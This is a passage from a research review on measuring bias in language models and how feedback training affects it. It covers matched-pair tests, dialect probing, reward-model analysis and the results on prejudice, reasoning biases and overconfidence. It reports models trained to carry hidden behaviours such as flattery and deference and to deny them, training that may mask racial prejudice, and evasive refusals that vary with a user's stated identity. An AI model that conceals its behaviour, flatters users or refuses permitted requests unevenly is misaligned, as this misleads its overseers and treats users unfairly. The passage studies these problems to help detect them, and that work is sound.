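where D is the share of pairs with different verdicts and d is the net lean. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a lean that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. With D = 0.10 and d = 0.03, the tester needs about 870 pairs. About 87 of them would get different verdicts, typically 57 for Thomas and 30 for Fatima.

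With only 200 pairs, the test would detect a 3-point lean about 27% of the time, so a negative result would be weak evidence that the lean is absent. Detecting a 1-point lean would take about 7,800 pairs. Showing that training changed the lean by 3 points would take roughly twice as many pairs as showing that a 3-point lean exists, if random variation in the original model's verdicts is unrelated to that in the trained model's.

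Pairing still saves a lot of work. If the tester used different applications for each name, and the model accepted about half of them, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 4,400 applications per name. Differences in the applicants' qualifications would add noise that matched pairs remove.

A model that samples its answers may judge the same letter differently on two occasions, so some verdicts differ for reasons unrelated to the name. Submitting some letters twice unchanged shows how often this happens. The tester should also decide in advance which groups of cases to examine separately, since a model might favour Thomas for engineering jobs and Fatima for nursing jobs.

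Whether a feature is relevant can depend on the case. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, built medical questions in matched versions, with and without a detail about the patient's gender, age or race. One of the biases they studied concerned diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women. The disease is more common in women, so a careful doctor would give a patient's sex some weight when the other evidence is unclear. A diagnosis that changes with the patient's sex is better evidence of bias when the other details already settle the case.

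### The same content in two dialects

Dialect is harder to vary than a name because it affects the whole text. Sociolinguists developed the matched-guise test for this purpose in 1960. Participants hear the same excerpt in two accents and answer questions about the speakers (*Aligning to What?*, 2025).

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* and found covert prejudice. In their method, matched-guise probing, the model reads a text in African American English or Standard American English, and the researchers measure which words it associates with the writer. For example, the model might read "She be working late" or "She usually works late", followed by a request to complete the sentence "A person who says this tends to be". If the model gives "lazy" a probability of 6% after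 one version and 4% after the other, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 0.41. Averaging this figure over many texts shows whether the association is systematic.

An earlier version of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), describes two designs. In the meaning-matched design, both texts have the same content, so dialect is the only intended difference. Only this design shows that the dialect itself caused a difference in the model's judgments. The other design uses texts with different content, because speakers of a dialect may tend to write about different topics, and leaving those topics out could underestimate the harm in real use.

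A direct test names the group or dialect in the prompt, while an indirect test leaves the model to infer it. A model that answers fairly when the dialect is named but unfairly when it has to infer the dialect shows the pattern expected if training hid the bias without removing it. Showing that training produced this pattern requires running both tests on the model from before feedback training as well.

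The format of a test can also affect how much bias it finds. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate equivalent tweets either separately or together, and found more bias when the models rated them together. If a recruiter uses a model to rank applicants, a test of separate ratings could understate the bias in that ranking.

Matched texts are also difficult to write. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes a test with 260 sentences in four varieties of English. The African American English came from real tweets, but a language model wrote the versions in Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Although two native speakers of Nigerian English checked the model's versions, these still reflect what it learned about those varieties, which may be closer to a stereotype than to how people write.

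### Changes of wording and order

A judgment should also stay the same when the prompt is reworded. If a model marks an essay 62 when the prompt asks for "a mark" and 71 when it asks for "a score", the wording has affected the result. To test comparisons, the tester asks which of two essays is better, then swaps their order and asks again. A model that chooses the first essay both times has responded to position. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found biases related to answer order.

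Repeating a test helps separate such effects from noise, but taking a majority vote over several runs makes a weak bias look stronger, as a majority vote among raters does. Averaging the runs preserves the size of the bias.

### Examining the labels and the reward model

These tests can show that agreement rose from 30% to 45% after training, but not why. Researchers examine the preference labels and the reward model to find the cause.

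*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared an open reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF, a dataset of 160,800 pairs of answers. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, were "spoilers" that the reward model might learn by accident.

The researchers then calculated each feature's imprint, the number of points by which it changes the reward when the other labelled features stay the same. Training raised the imprint of harmlessness, a target feature, from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence, a spoiler feature, from 1.40 to 0.81. The training therefore worked as intended on these two features.

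Alignment resistance is the share of answer pairs in which the reward model, after training, scores the answer the rater rejected above the one the rater chose. It was 26%. In some of these pairs, which made up 8% of all pairs, the model had agreed with the rater before training.

| Reward model and rater, before → after training | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater |
|---|---|---|
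| Disagreed → agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Agreed → agreed | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed → disagreed | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed → disagreed | 8% | 47% |

The last column must leave out ties, because GPT-4 Turbo rated 73% of pairs as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness. Resistance is not always an error, because this measure treats the rater's choice as correct and would count a reward model as resistant if it failed to learn a rater's bias. Many pairs were nearly indistinguishable, and Revel and colleagues think unclear labels explain part of the result.

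For their third measure, alignment robustness, Revel and colleagues had a small language model change the tone of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. The odds that it would switch to favoring the rejected answer rose by a factor of 1.13 when the preferred answer became less positive, and by 1.12 when the rejected answer became more positive. A factor of 1.13 would raise a 10% risk to about 11%, so tone had a small effect.

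Feature imprints can mislead when a labelled feature is correlated with an unlabelled one. If cheerful answers contain fewer spelling mistakes, a reward model that penalizes spelling mistakes will appear to reward cheerfulness. Rewriting each answer in a different tone would solve this problem if nothing else changed, but in practice the language models that do the rewriting also tidy up spelling and formatting.

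In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) corrected for this by rewriting twice. The first rewrite removed the feature, the second restored it, and they compared the two rewrites. Both had gone through the rewriter, so the accidental improvements tend to cancel.

The researchers tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. A rewrite that started with a consonant also corrected the spelling and scored −5.6, so a single rewrite would suggest that the opening vowel lowered the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel and still scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the dataset, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many mistakes the researchers added,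 while the other estimates became increasingly wrong.

On real reward models, the method gave a much smaller estimate of the effect of length than simply comparing long and short answers did, so some reported length bias may come from how researchers measured it. One model built to reduce length bias had improved less than it seemed and may have begun to penalise complexity, a possible case of displacement. But Fein and colleagues found problems with length in their later tests, so measurement error probably does not explain all of the length bias.

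Double rewriting assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of accidental change in both directions, and that the effect of these changes on the reward does not depend on the feature being tested. It estimates the causal effect of agreement alone, while the reward gap includes every reason why agreeing answers score higher. If they score higher only because they are better written, the causal effect is zero, but weak training still makes agreement more common. To predict that change, a developer needs the reward gap on the starting model's own answers. The causal estimate helps the developer find what to fix.

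### Finding preferences that nobody listed

Both methods require a list of features. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, let the features emerge from the data in three steps:

- They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one answer's list from the other's, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a network that describes each pair with a few features from a small set, here about four out of 32.
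- A language model compared pairs in which a feature was strong and described it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers kept a description only if another model could use it to recognise the feature in new pairs.
- They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

Across seven datasets, these features captured on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance. They also revealed preferences that few developers would intend. In LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were harmful. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 points, which could teach a model to sound too sure.

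Community Alignment's raters chose answers about environmental sustainability less often, by 34 points, mostly because the topic was irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to score such answers lower even when sustainability is relevant.

The features show only correlations. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers because the number lists probably do not represent correctness. Their main analysis leaves out the user's prompt, so it could easily miss whether a reply agrees with the user's false belief. The method is better suited to finding unexpected tastes than to measuring agreement with false beliefs, the running example.

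The method in *RewardExplainer* (2026) started from 50 pairs of answers and identified six features that a reward model might wrongly favour, including padding and prestigious-sounding language. The method in *UNMASK* (2026) found known biases towards length and formatting in the benchmark RewardBench 2 without being given a list of biases to look for. Headings helped to predict the preferred answer in the part of that benchmark meant to test factual accuracy, so a reward model could do well there partly by recognising the layout.

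### Probes inside the model

A user's dialect or opinion may affect a trained model internally without showing in its answer. To look for such effects, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* uses probes to estimate the feedback signal a model learned and compares that estimate with the feedback the model actually received.

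A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that it affects the model's judgments, since a model has to represent dialect in some form to understand it. An unsuccessful probe is also inconclusive, because the test may have been too small. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends calculating in advance how many texts a probe needs to detect an effect of a given size, and describing a negative result from a smaller sample as underpowered. If only some of the texts in a dialect sample contain features of that dialect, the rest dilute the difference and no classifier can fully recover it. The choice of layer also matters, since the last layer was rarely the best one to probe.

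### How a test can mislead

An AI grader may share the tested model's bias. In Revel and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the rater both before and after training. The agreement between the two models does not by itself show whether the rater labelled those pairs carelessly or the models shared a mistaken standard for a good answer. Revel and colleagues warn of circularity, and some of their feature labels changed when a different model assigned them.

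A grader can also make a model look improved when training has only made its errors harder to notice. Suppose the starting model and the trained model both agree with false beliefs 30% of the time. The grader detects 80% of the starting model's blunt agreement but only 40% of the trained model's subtler agreement, and wrongly flags 2% of the other answers from each. The measured rate would fall from 25% to 13%, although the true rate is still 30%. The developer could discover this by having people check a random sample of each model's answers. On factual questions, giving the grader the answer key also helps.

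Test items that appeared in the training data cause a similar problem. If developers train on prompts that say "I think the answer is B", the model may learn to resist that sentence and little else. Testing with new wordings can reveal this, but only if there are enough of them. *CleanScore* (2026) compares models' scores on published questions with their scores on fresh versions. It tests this method by adding an artificial advantage to the published versions and counting how often the method detects it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

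| Questions tested | Advantage of 2 points | Advantage of 5 points | Advantage of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 200 | 22% | 56% | 100% |
| 800 | 82% | 100% | 100% |

With 100 questions, the method would almost always miss even a very large advantage.

Testing many features makes a false alarm more likely. If a developer tests 20 features that have no effect, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, so each test would need to meet a threshold of 0.25%. In the job application example, this raises the number of pairs needed from 870 to about 1,660. Revel and colleagues used the correction, as did Movva and colleagues. The developer has to choose the comparisons in advance, because a correction for 20 tests is too weak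 if the developer tried 200 and reported the best 20.

A test can find only the errors it covers. Searching the preference data for unexpected features is one way to identify more errors to test for. An investigator can also talk to the model freely, but then nobody knows how many errors the investigator missed.

### Planting a bias to test the auditors

Researchers can measure what auditors miss by training a known bias into a model and asking the auditors to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users or opposing AI regulation, and used four training recipes for each behaviour. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

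An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if an AI judge decided that any of the ten was right. Using ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had another model write many opening passages for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Agents did best on one group of models trained on documents describing the behaviour, succeeding in 51.3% of audits on average across the tools. They did worst on models trained on example conversations and then more strongly trained not to confess. On those models the average was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about 2 points.

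The agents' tools also affected which biases they found. Using only conversation, the agents identified deference to users, the behaviour closest to the running example, in 17 of 64 audits. When they could also read conversations generated by Petri, an automated testing system, they identified it in 41. But they found a bias about animal welfare in 37 audits, down from 60, apparently because they relied on Petri's conversations and explored less themselves.

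The chance of finding a bias that ordinary feedback training has left behind could be higher or lower than these rates. The auditors' task was easier because they knew there was something to find, had ten guesses and faced no penalty for wrong ones. The researchers had also planted each behaviour deliberately and narrowly, which may leave clearer traces than a bias learned from thousands of mixed labels. Other features of the tests made the task harder, especially the training against confession. A more capable investigator might also do better than Haiku 4.5.

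False alarms need to be measured separately. In open-ended audits described in *Distill to Detect* (2026), the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy in about 25% of sessions, although nobody had planted one. In about 60% of those sessions, it was the auditor's only conclusion. The researchers therefore measured success by how often independent sessions found the same preference, instead of accepting any single positive report.

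In the same study, a small model kept its planted preference after further reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 68.5% to 78.5%. Auditors using the study's detection method found the hidden preference in 28 of 30 sessions. The training rewarded only correct answers, so it did not directly discourage an unrelated preference.

Planting a quirk crudely can also damage the model and distort the test. Wang and colleagues took 19 small models with planted quirks and tried to detect the quirks with the logit lens, a tool that turns a model's intermediate activations into words. The tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76, so the damage may partly explain why an auditor fails. Some models trained on descriptive documents also carried obvious traces of their training, which would make an auditor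 seem more capable than it is.

Even when an audit's success rate is known reliably, a negative result leaves considerable doubt. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain bias, and an audit that would detect it 35.5% of the time and never raises a false alarm finds nothing, the chance falls only to 39%. With a 58% success rate, the chance would fall to 30%. Running the same audit again may add little, because an auditor that asks similar questions each time will tend to miss the same things.

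A developer could get a more relevant success rate by planting a bias in the same way the suspected bias would have entered the model. In the running example, the developer would add a known preference for agreement to the labels, train a copy of the model on them, and check whether the usual tests detect the change. Wang and colleagues found that planting biases with DPO kept models closer to the original than supervised fine-tuning did. Using DPO should therefore make the test more realistic, but the result for a bias of known size in one model still can't establish how well the tests would find a different bias.

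## Which errors have survived feedback training: prejudice, reasoning biases and overconfidence

Few studies of bias test the same model before and after feedback training. Their results suggest that the effect of training depends on the type of error.

### Early results from InstructGPT

OpenAI made feedback training standard with InstructGPT, which it trained from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compared the two models. InstructGPT's answers on TruthfulQA were more truthful and informative, by a small but significant margin. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request, human evaluators found the two models about equally toxic.

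InstructGPT showed no less social bias than GPT-3 on modified versions of Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. Both are sets of paired sentences, and the sentences in each pair differ in a detail such as a pronoun or a social group.

The way raters label answers may help explain the difference. A rater who compares two answers to one prompt can see that one is insulting, but not that the model would have answered differently if the prompt had mentioned a man instead of a woman. The labels therefore contain no direct information about whether the model treats similar people alike. A reward model has the same limitation, since it learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt. If biased and unbiased answers get the same reward, idealised training leaves the bias as common as it was.

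The InstructGPT comparison covers instruction tuning and preference training together, so it doesn't show which of the two made the model more truthful.

### Stated and dialect-based stereotypes

A model can show prejudice about dialect without mentioning race, which makes the error particularly hard for raters to notice. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* compares GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which had been through human feedback training. The researchers identified the adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans, first by naming the group and then by matched-guise probing, which shows the model only a text in African American English. They scored the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

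| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourability, group named | −0.22 | 1.05 | below 0.001 |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 | 0.6 |
| Strength of stereotypes, group named | 0.14 | −0.12 | below 0.05 |
| Strength of stereotypes, dialect only | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.3 |

When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-3's top adjectives included "aggressive" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's included "brilliant" and "imaginative". For texts in African American English, GPT-3's list began with "dirty" and "ignorant", and GPT-3.5's began with "lazy" and "aggressive".

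The dialect-based stereotypes may have changed despite the p-value of 0.6. The published averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a fall in favourability of about 0.3 points to a gain of about 0.6. Even a 0.6-point gain would be less than half of the 1.27 points by which the stated stereotypes improved.

This is the pattern that masking would produce, and Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback training teaches models to conceal racism. The comparison does not fully establish this, because OpenAI may have changed more than the feedback between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The study also contains evidence of another cause. Compared with the stereotypes psychologists have recorded in people, those of RoBERTa and T5, two older models with no human feedback training, were more negative than any when based on dialect and more positive than any when stated openly. Larger models also showed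 less stated prejudice and more dialect prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers recognise open racism and filter it out of training text, but leave prejudice about dialect in place. Feedback training could widen the gap between stated and dialect prejudice without being its only cause.

The remaining prejudice affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in Standard American English. When the researchers told the models that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

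### The same model before and after preference training

*Aligning to What?* provides a better test of feedback training, because the researchers trained the models themselves and kept the starting versions. They trained Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF with DPO and two other methods:

- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which, like DPO, learns from labelled pairs without a reward model.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which samples several answers to a prompt, here four, and compares each one's reward with the average of the others.

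All three runs started from the base model. An additional DPO run started from a version of it first instruction-tuned on 100,000 examples, so the two kinds of training could be studied separately.

The researchers then measured how strongly each model associated a list of personality traits with each dialect, and plotted the results against how favourable people consider each trait. An unbiased model would produce a flat line at zero. Llama 3 produced a U-shaped curve, because it associated both very good and very bad traits with African American English and more neutral ones with Standard American English. ORPO changed the curve more than some of the other methods, but the U shape remained after all three.

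The scores for individual traits did change. After DPO on the base model, the average log-ratio between the two dialects rose by 0.175 for texts with matched meaning, which increases the ratio by about 19%. When DPO followed instruction tuning, the log-ratio rose by 0.053, which increases the ratio by about 5%. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning makes a model's biases more resistant to later change. However, the average covers both good and bad traits, so its rise does not show whether the prejudice became stronger.

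They also trained for three passes through the data instead of one, tried two other preference datasets, and repeated the DPO experiment on Mistral 7B. In another run, they used about 75,000 preference examples that GPT-3.5 had translated into African American English, which moved the traits somewhat further towards the dialect. None of these changes removed the overall pattern. When the texts differed in content as well as dialect, almost every model in the study associated less prestigious jobs with African American English.

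These experiments show residual bias rather than masking. When the prompts named African Americans, every model still associated them with unfavourable traits on average, so a direct test would have found the error. Associations with named racial groups did change more than dialect-based ones, as one would expect if feedback training hid prejudice, but the measurements for named groups were imprecise because few words name a racial group.

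Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more post-training, produced a flatter curve for texts with matched meaning. But the whole curve was below zero, so the model associated nearly all of the traits more strongly with Standard American English. The researchers interpret this as a new bias that appeared as the old one shrank. The curve may also have been below zero because the model gave more probability to words outside the list after a text in African American English.

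These results do not rule out a larger effect from better data or more intensive training. The researchers used LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They also acknowledge that the preference datasets were not designed to correct dialect prejudice.

### Dialect and stated identity in newer models

In 2026, two groups compared newer models' responses to prompts that name an identity or dialect with their responses to prompts where the writing only suggests it. Neither group tested the models as they were before feedback training.

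In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics. In some requests, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish, the informal English of Singapore.

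Qwen completed every sentence. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail to complete a sentence when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be White. The difference between users who wrote in African American English and those who wrote in standard English was only 0.6 points. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak" and suggest that safety training makes models sensitive to explicit identity words but not to dialect.

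Their counts support the narrower conclusion that African American English led to fewer evasive replies than a stated Black identity, but not fewer than standard English with no stated identity. Of Gemma's 1,743 failures, 38 were outright refusals and the rest were evasive replies, such as a request for the full prompt. Gemma gave 630 evasive replies to the user who claimed to be Black, 116 to the user who wrote in African American English, and 95 to the user who wrote in standard English without stating an identity. The user who wrote in Singlish received 16, fewer than the user who wrote in standard English.

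Differences in tone were very small. Haq and Saldías used a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is negative towards the people it describes, and compared the models' completions with the original Wikipedia text. Relative to the White user in the same condition, completions were 0.005 less negative for the user who claimed to be Black and 0.006 more negative for the user who wrote in African American English. For the Singaporean user, they were 0.008 less negative when the user stated the identity and 0.016 more negative when the user wrote in dialect. This pattern fits the idea that training makes models more careful when a user names a group, but without a comparison with the starting models, that explanation is an inference. Haq and Saldías also used only one invented instruction to represent each dialect.

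The results in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* fit the masking account less well. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits from 1 to 5. They reported the rating gaps between the two versions of a tweet as Cohen's d, which here is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

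When the three models rated tweets separately, they all rated the standard English versions as more articulate, with gaps of 0.59 to 0.69. The gaps in ratings for determination were below 0.2. When DeepSeek-V3 was given both versions together, its gaps were 52% larger on average.

Labelling the tweets by dialect reduced the bias when Llama and DeepSeek-V3 rated tweets separately, but increased the gaps when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini compared two tweets. Those last two models have therefore not simply learned to be fair when a prompt mentions dialect. A model's behaviour can depend on the task as well as on whether the prompt is explicit. These results do not directly contradict the comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because the labels named a dialect rather than a racial group.

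Some bias was visible only in the probabilities behind the ratings. Llama could give both versions of a tweet the same score for intelligence while assigning a higher probability to low scores for the version in African American English. A system that ranked applicants by those probabilities could still disadvantage people who write in African American English.

The researchers also trained Llama to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard English version. When Llama rated the two versions separately, this training reduced the gap for half of the traits, although the paper's introduction and results section differ on which ones. When it rated them side by side, the gap fell for four traits and rose for eight.

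Reward models may contribute to dialect prejudice too. Haq and Saldías cite Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often ranked them lower. Training a language model with such a reward model could make it less likely to write in the dialect, but the finding doesn't show whether it would also worsen the language model's opinion of people who do.

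### Reasoning biases and instruction tuning

Language models also make some of the reasoning errors that psychologists have documented in people. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested for three of them:

- In the decoy effect, adding a clearly inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option it resembles.
- In the certainty effect, people give too much weight to a guaranteed result compared with a likely one.
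- In belief bias, people judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises.

"Instructed to Bias" found stronger cognitive biases in instruction-tuned models such as Flan-T5, Mistral-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been trained on human feedback, but Flan-T5 had only instruction tuning, so preference labels can't explain the increase in its biases.

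Two years later, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found a less consistent effect. They scored each bias from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model tends to make the error people typically make, a negative score means it shifts in the opposite direction, and zero means no systematic effect. The table gives the scores before and after instruction tuning for T5 and for OLMo, an open model with published training data.

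| Bias | T5 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.00 → −0.13 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.04 → −0.32 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.00 → 0.53 |

Instruction tuning increased all three scores in T5. In OLMo, it increased one and pushed the other two below zero.

The scores near zero before tuning are hard to interpret. A model that does not understand the question and answers at random also scores about zero, because the misleading detail makes no difference to its answers. Instruction tuning could then reveal a bias that the base model already had but could not express, which Itzhak and colleagues call a latent bias.

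To find out where the biases came from, the researchers swapped the two models' instruction data. They trained versions of both OLMo 7B and T5 11B on Tulu 2, a set of conversations, and other versions on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each combination with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the initial values of the added weights. They tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases, 30 of which came from a benchmark with 1,000 test cases for each bias.

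Models with the same base had more similar bias scores than models trained on the same instruction data. If the instruction data had caused the biases, models that shared it should have had similar scores whatever their base. The average distance between two models' sets of scores was 1.18 if they had the same base and 1.33 if they did not, compared with 1.24 if they had the same instruction data and 1.28 if they did not. Versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fully trained on shared instruction datasets showed the same pattern.

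The pretrained model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, but the groups were not sharply separated. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03 on a clustering measure where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means completely distinct ones. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so some of the difference between them may not come from their pretraining text.

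The random seed also affected the scores. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, although the data were identical. A researcher who compares a single trained model with its starting version could mistake this variation for an effect of the training method. Averages over the three seeds were more reliable, but they correlated only moderately with the original tuned models' scores (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

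This study's conclusion about pretraining may not apply to preference training, which it did not test. Feedback that directly targets an error can override what a model learned earlier. When Horter and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on feedback from simulated raters who usually chose the erroneous answer, the model gave almost no correct answers. But ordinary preference data probably contain far fewer comparisons that depend on a specific reasoning error.

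### Whether later models and longer reasoning help

Some reasoning errors have become less common. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, cites a study by Hagendorff and colleagues, who found that intuitive errors in earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. He also cites Knipper and colleagues, who found that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were more resistant to framing, in which people choose differently when the same facts are described as gains or losses. The two models did not improve as much on other biases.

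Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If this works like careful thought in people, more of it should reduce intuitive errors. Kraishan tested this with seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen, using 30 management decisions from the same benchmark as Itzhak and colleagues. Each decision had a neutral version and a version with a misleading detail, and each model answered each version ten times. The score for a decision was

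direction × (average answer with the detail − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

where "direction" is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction people usually go. The table gives the average over all models and settings.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.16 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Framing | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | −0.91 to 0.03 |
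| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
| Availability | −0.04 | −0.07 to 0.01 |

Anchoring survived in every model. A score of 0.16 means that an irrelevant number moved the answer by about 1.6 options on an 11-option scale. The framing effect was the reverse of the one seen in people. Only these two results were statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests, because Kraishan used only five decisions for each bias.

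Kraishan suggests that preference training may have overcorrected the models, pushing them past neutrality. His experiment cannot confirm this, because it did not include the models as they were before that training. The negative score for loss aversion may not be an error. Kraishan says that someone who simply maximised the expected payoff would give the same pattern of answers. If so, the two versions of those decisions differed in something relevant, and a change of answer was justified.

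Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. The reasoning models' scores were 0.03 further from zero, in either direction, than those of the comparison models (interval −0.01 to 0.07). For the Anthropic and OpenAI models, Kraishan compared reasoning with no reasoning using largely or exactly the same weights, which tests the effect of extra computation more directly than comparing different models.

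The experiment can't show what happens when a model reasons for tens of thousands of tokens. Kraishan requested limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used about 117 whichever positive limit he set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used more, but their averages varied little between settings.

Asking models to repeat the numbers in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five decisions where Kraishan tried it. The average reduction was 0.015, less than a tenth of the original effect, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

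### Overconfidence

A model is calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a 70% chance of being right. Researchers often sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that the model's calibration error on part of MMLU rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. The average gap between confidence and accuracy therefore grew from less than 1 percentage point to more than 7. The comparison does not separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of feedback training.

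Feedback training can make a calibrated model overconfident even if raters have no preference for confident answers. Suppose a model correctly gives answer A a 70% chance and answer B 30%. Raters are equally uncertain and prefer A 70% of the time. The reward model learns to score A above B by the log-odds of 70%. Idealised training then adds β times that gap to the model's existing log-odds, which in effect counts similar evidence twice.

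| Chance before training, with raters equally uncertain | After training at β = 1 | After training at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 70% | 84% | 99% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If the model always picks A, its accuracy on questions like this is still 70%, so at β = 4 its confidence is almost 30 points too high.

A reward for correct answers has a similar effect. If A is right 70% of the time and B the other 30%, a model that always answers A earns an average reward of 0.7, while one that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns 0.58. Training for the highest reward therefore favours always answering A, and the model's answer probabilities no longer reflect its uncertainty.

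Yao and colleagues measured larger leads after post-training, with little change in accuracy, which fits this account. But they compared whole post-training recipes. Overconfidence is also not inevitable, since in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues it appeared only with a penalty for long answers.

In this example, training distorts the information about uncertainty but does not destroy it. The model is still more confident on the questions where it was more confident before training. A developer who knew β could divide the log-odds by 1 + β to recover the original probabilities. If training changes confidence by different amounts on similar questions, no single adjustment can recover them.

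Users usually see a model's words rather than its probabilities, and a model could assign 70% to an answer but still write that it is certain. Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that feedback training tends to make models express too much confidence. They traced this to reward models that gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, whatever the quality of the answer. Their two modified versions of PPO reduced the calibration error of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B while performing about as well as ordinary PPO. These results are more direct evidence than the GPT-4 comparison that the reward contributes to overconfidence.

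### Results by type of error

None of these comparisons shows that training completely removed an error. In the table, "residual bias" means that an error remained after training, whether or not training changed it.

| Error | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Untruthful or invented answers | GPT-3 and InstructGPT | Reduction |
| Toxic text | GPT-3 and InstructGPT | Reduction when the prompt asked for respect |
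| Social bias in paired sentences | GPT-3 and InstructGPT | No reduction |
| Racial stereotypes | GPT-3 and the later GPT-3.5 | Reduction when the prompt named the group, no clear change for dialect; masking by feedback training inferred |
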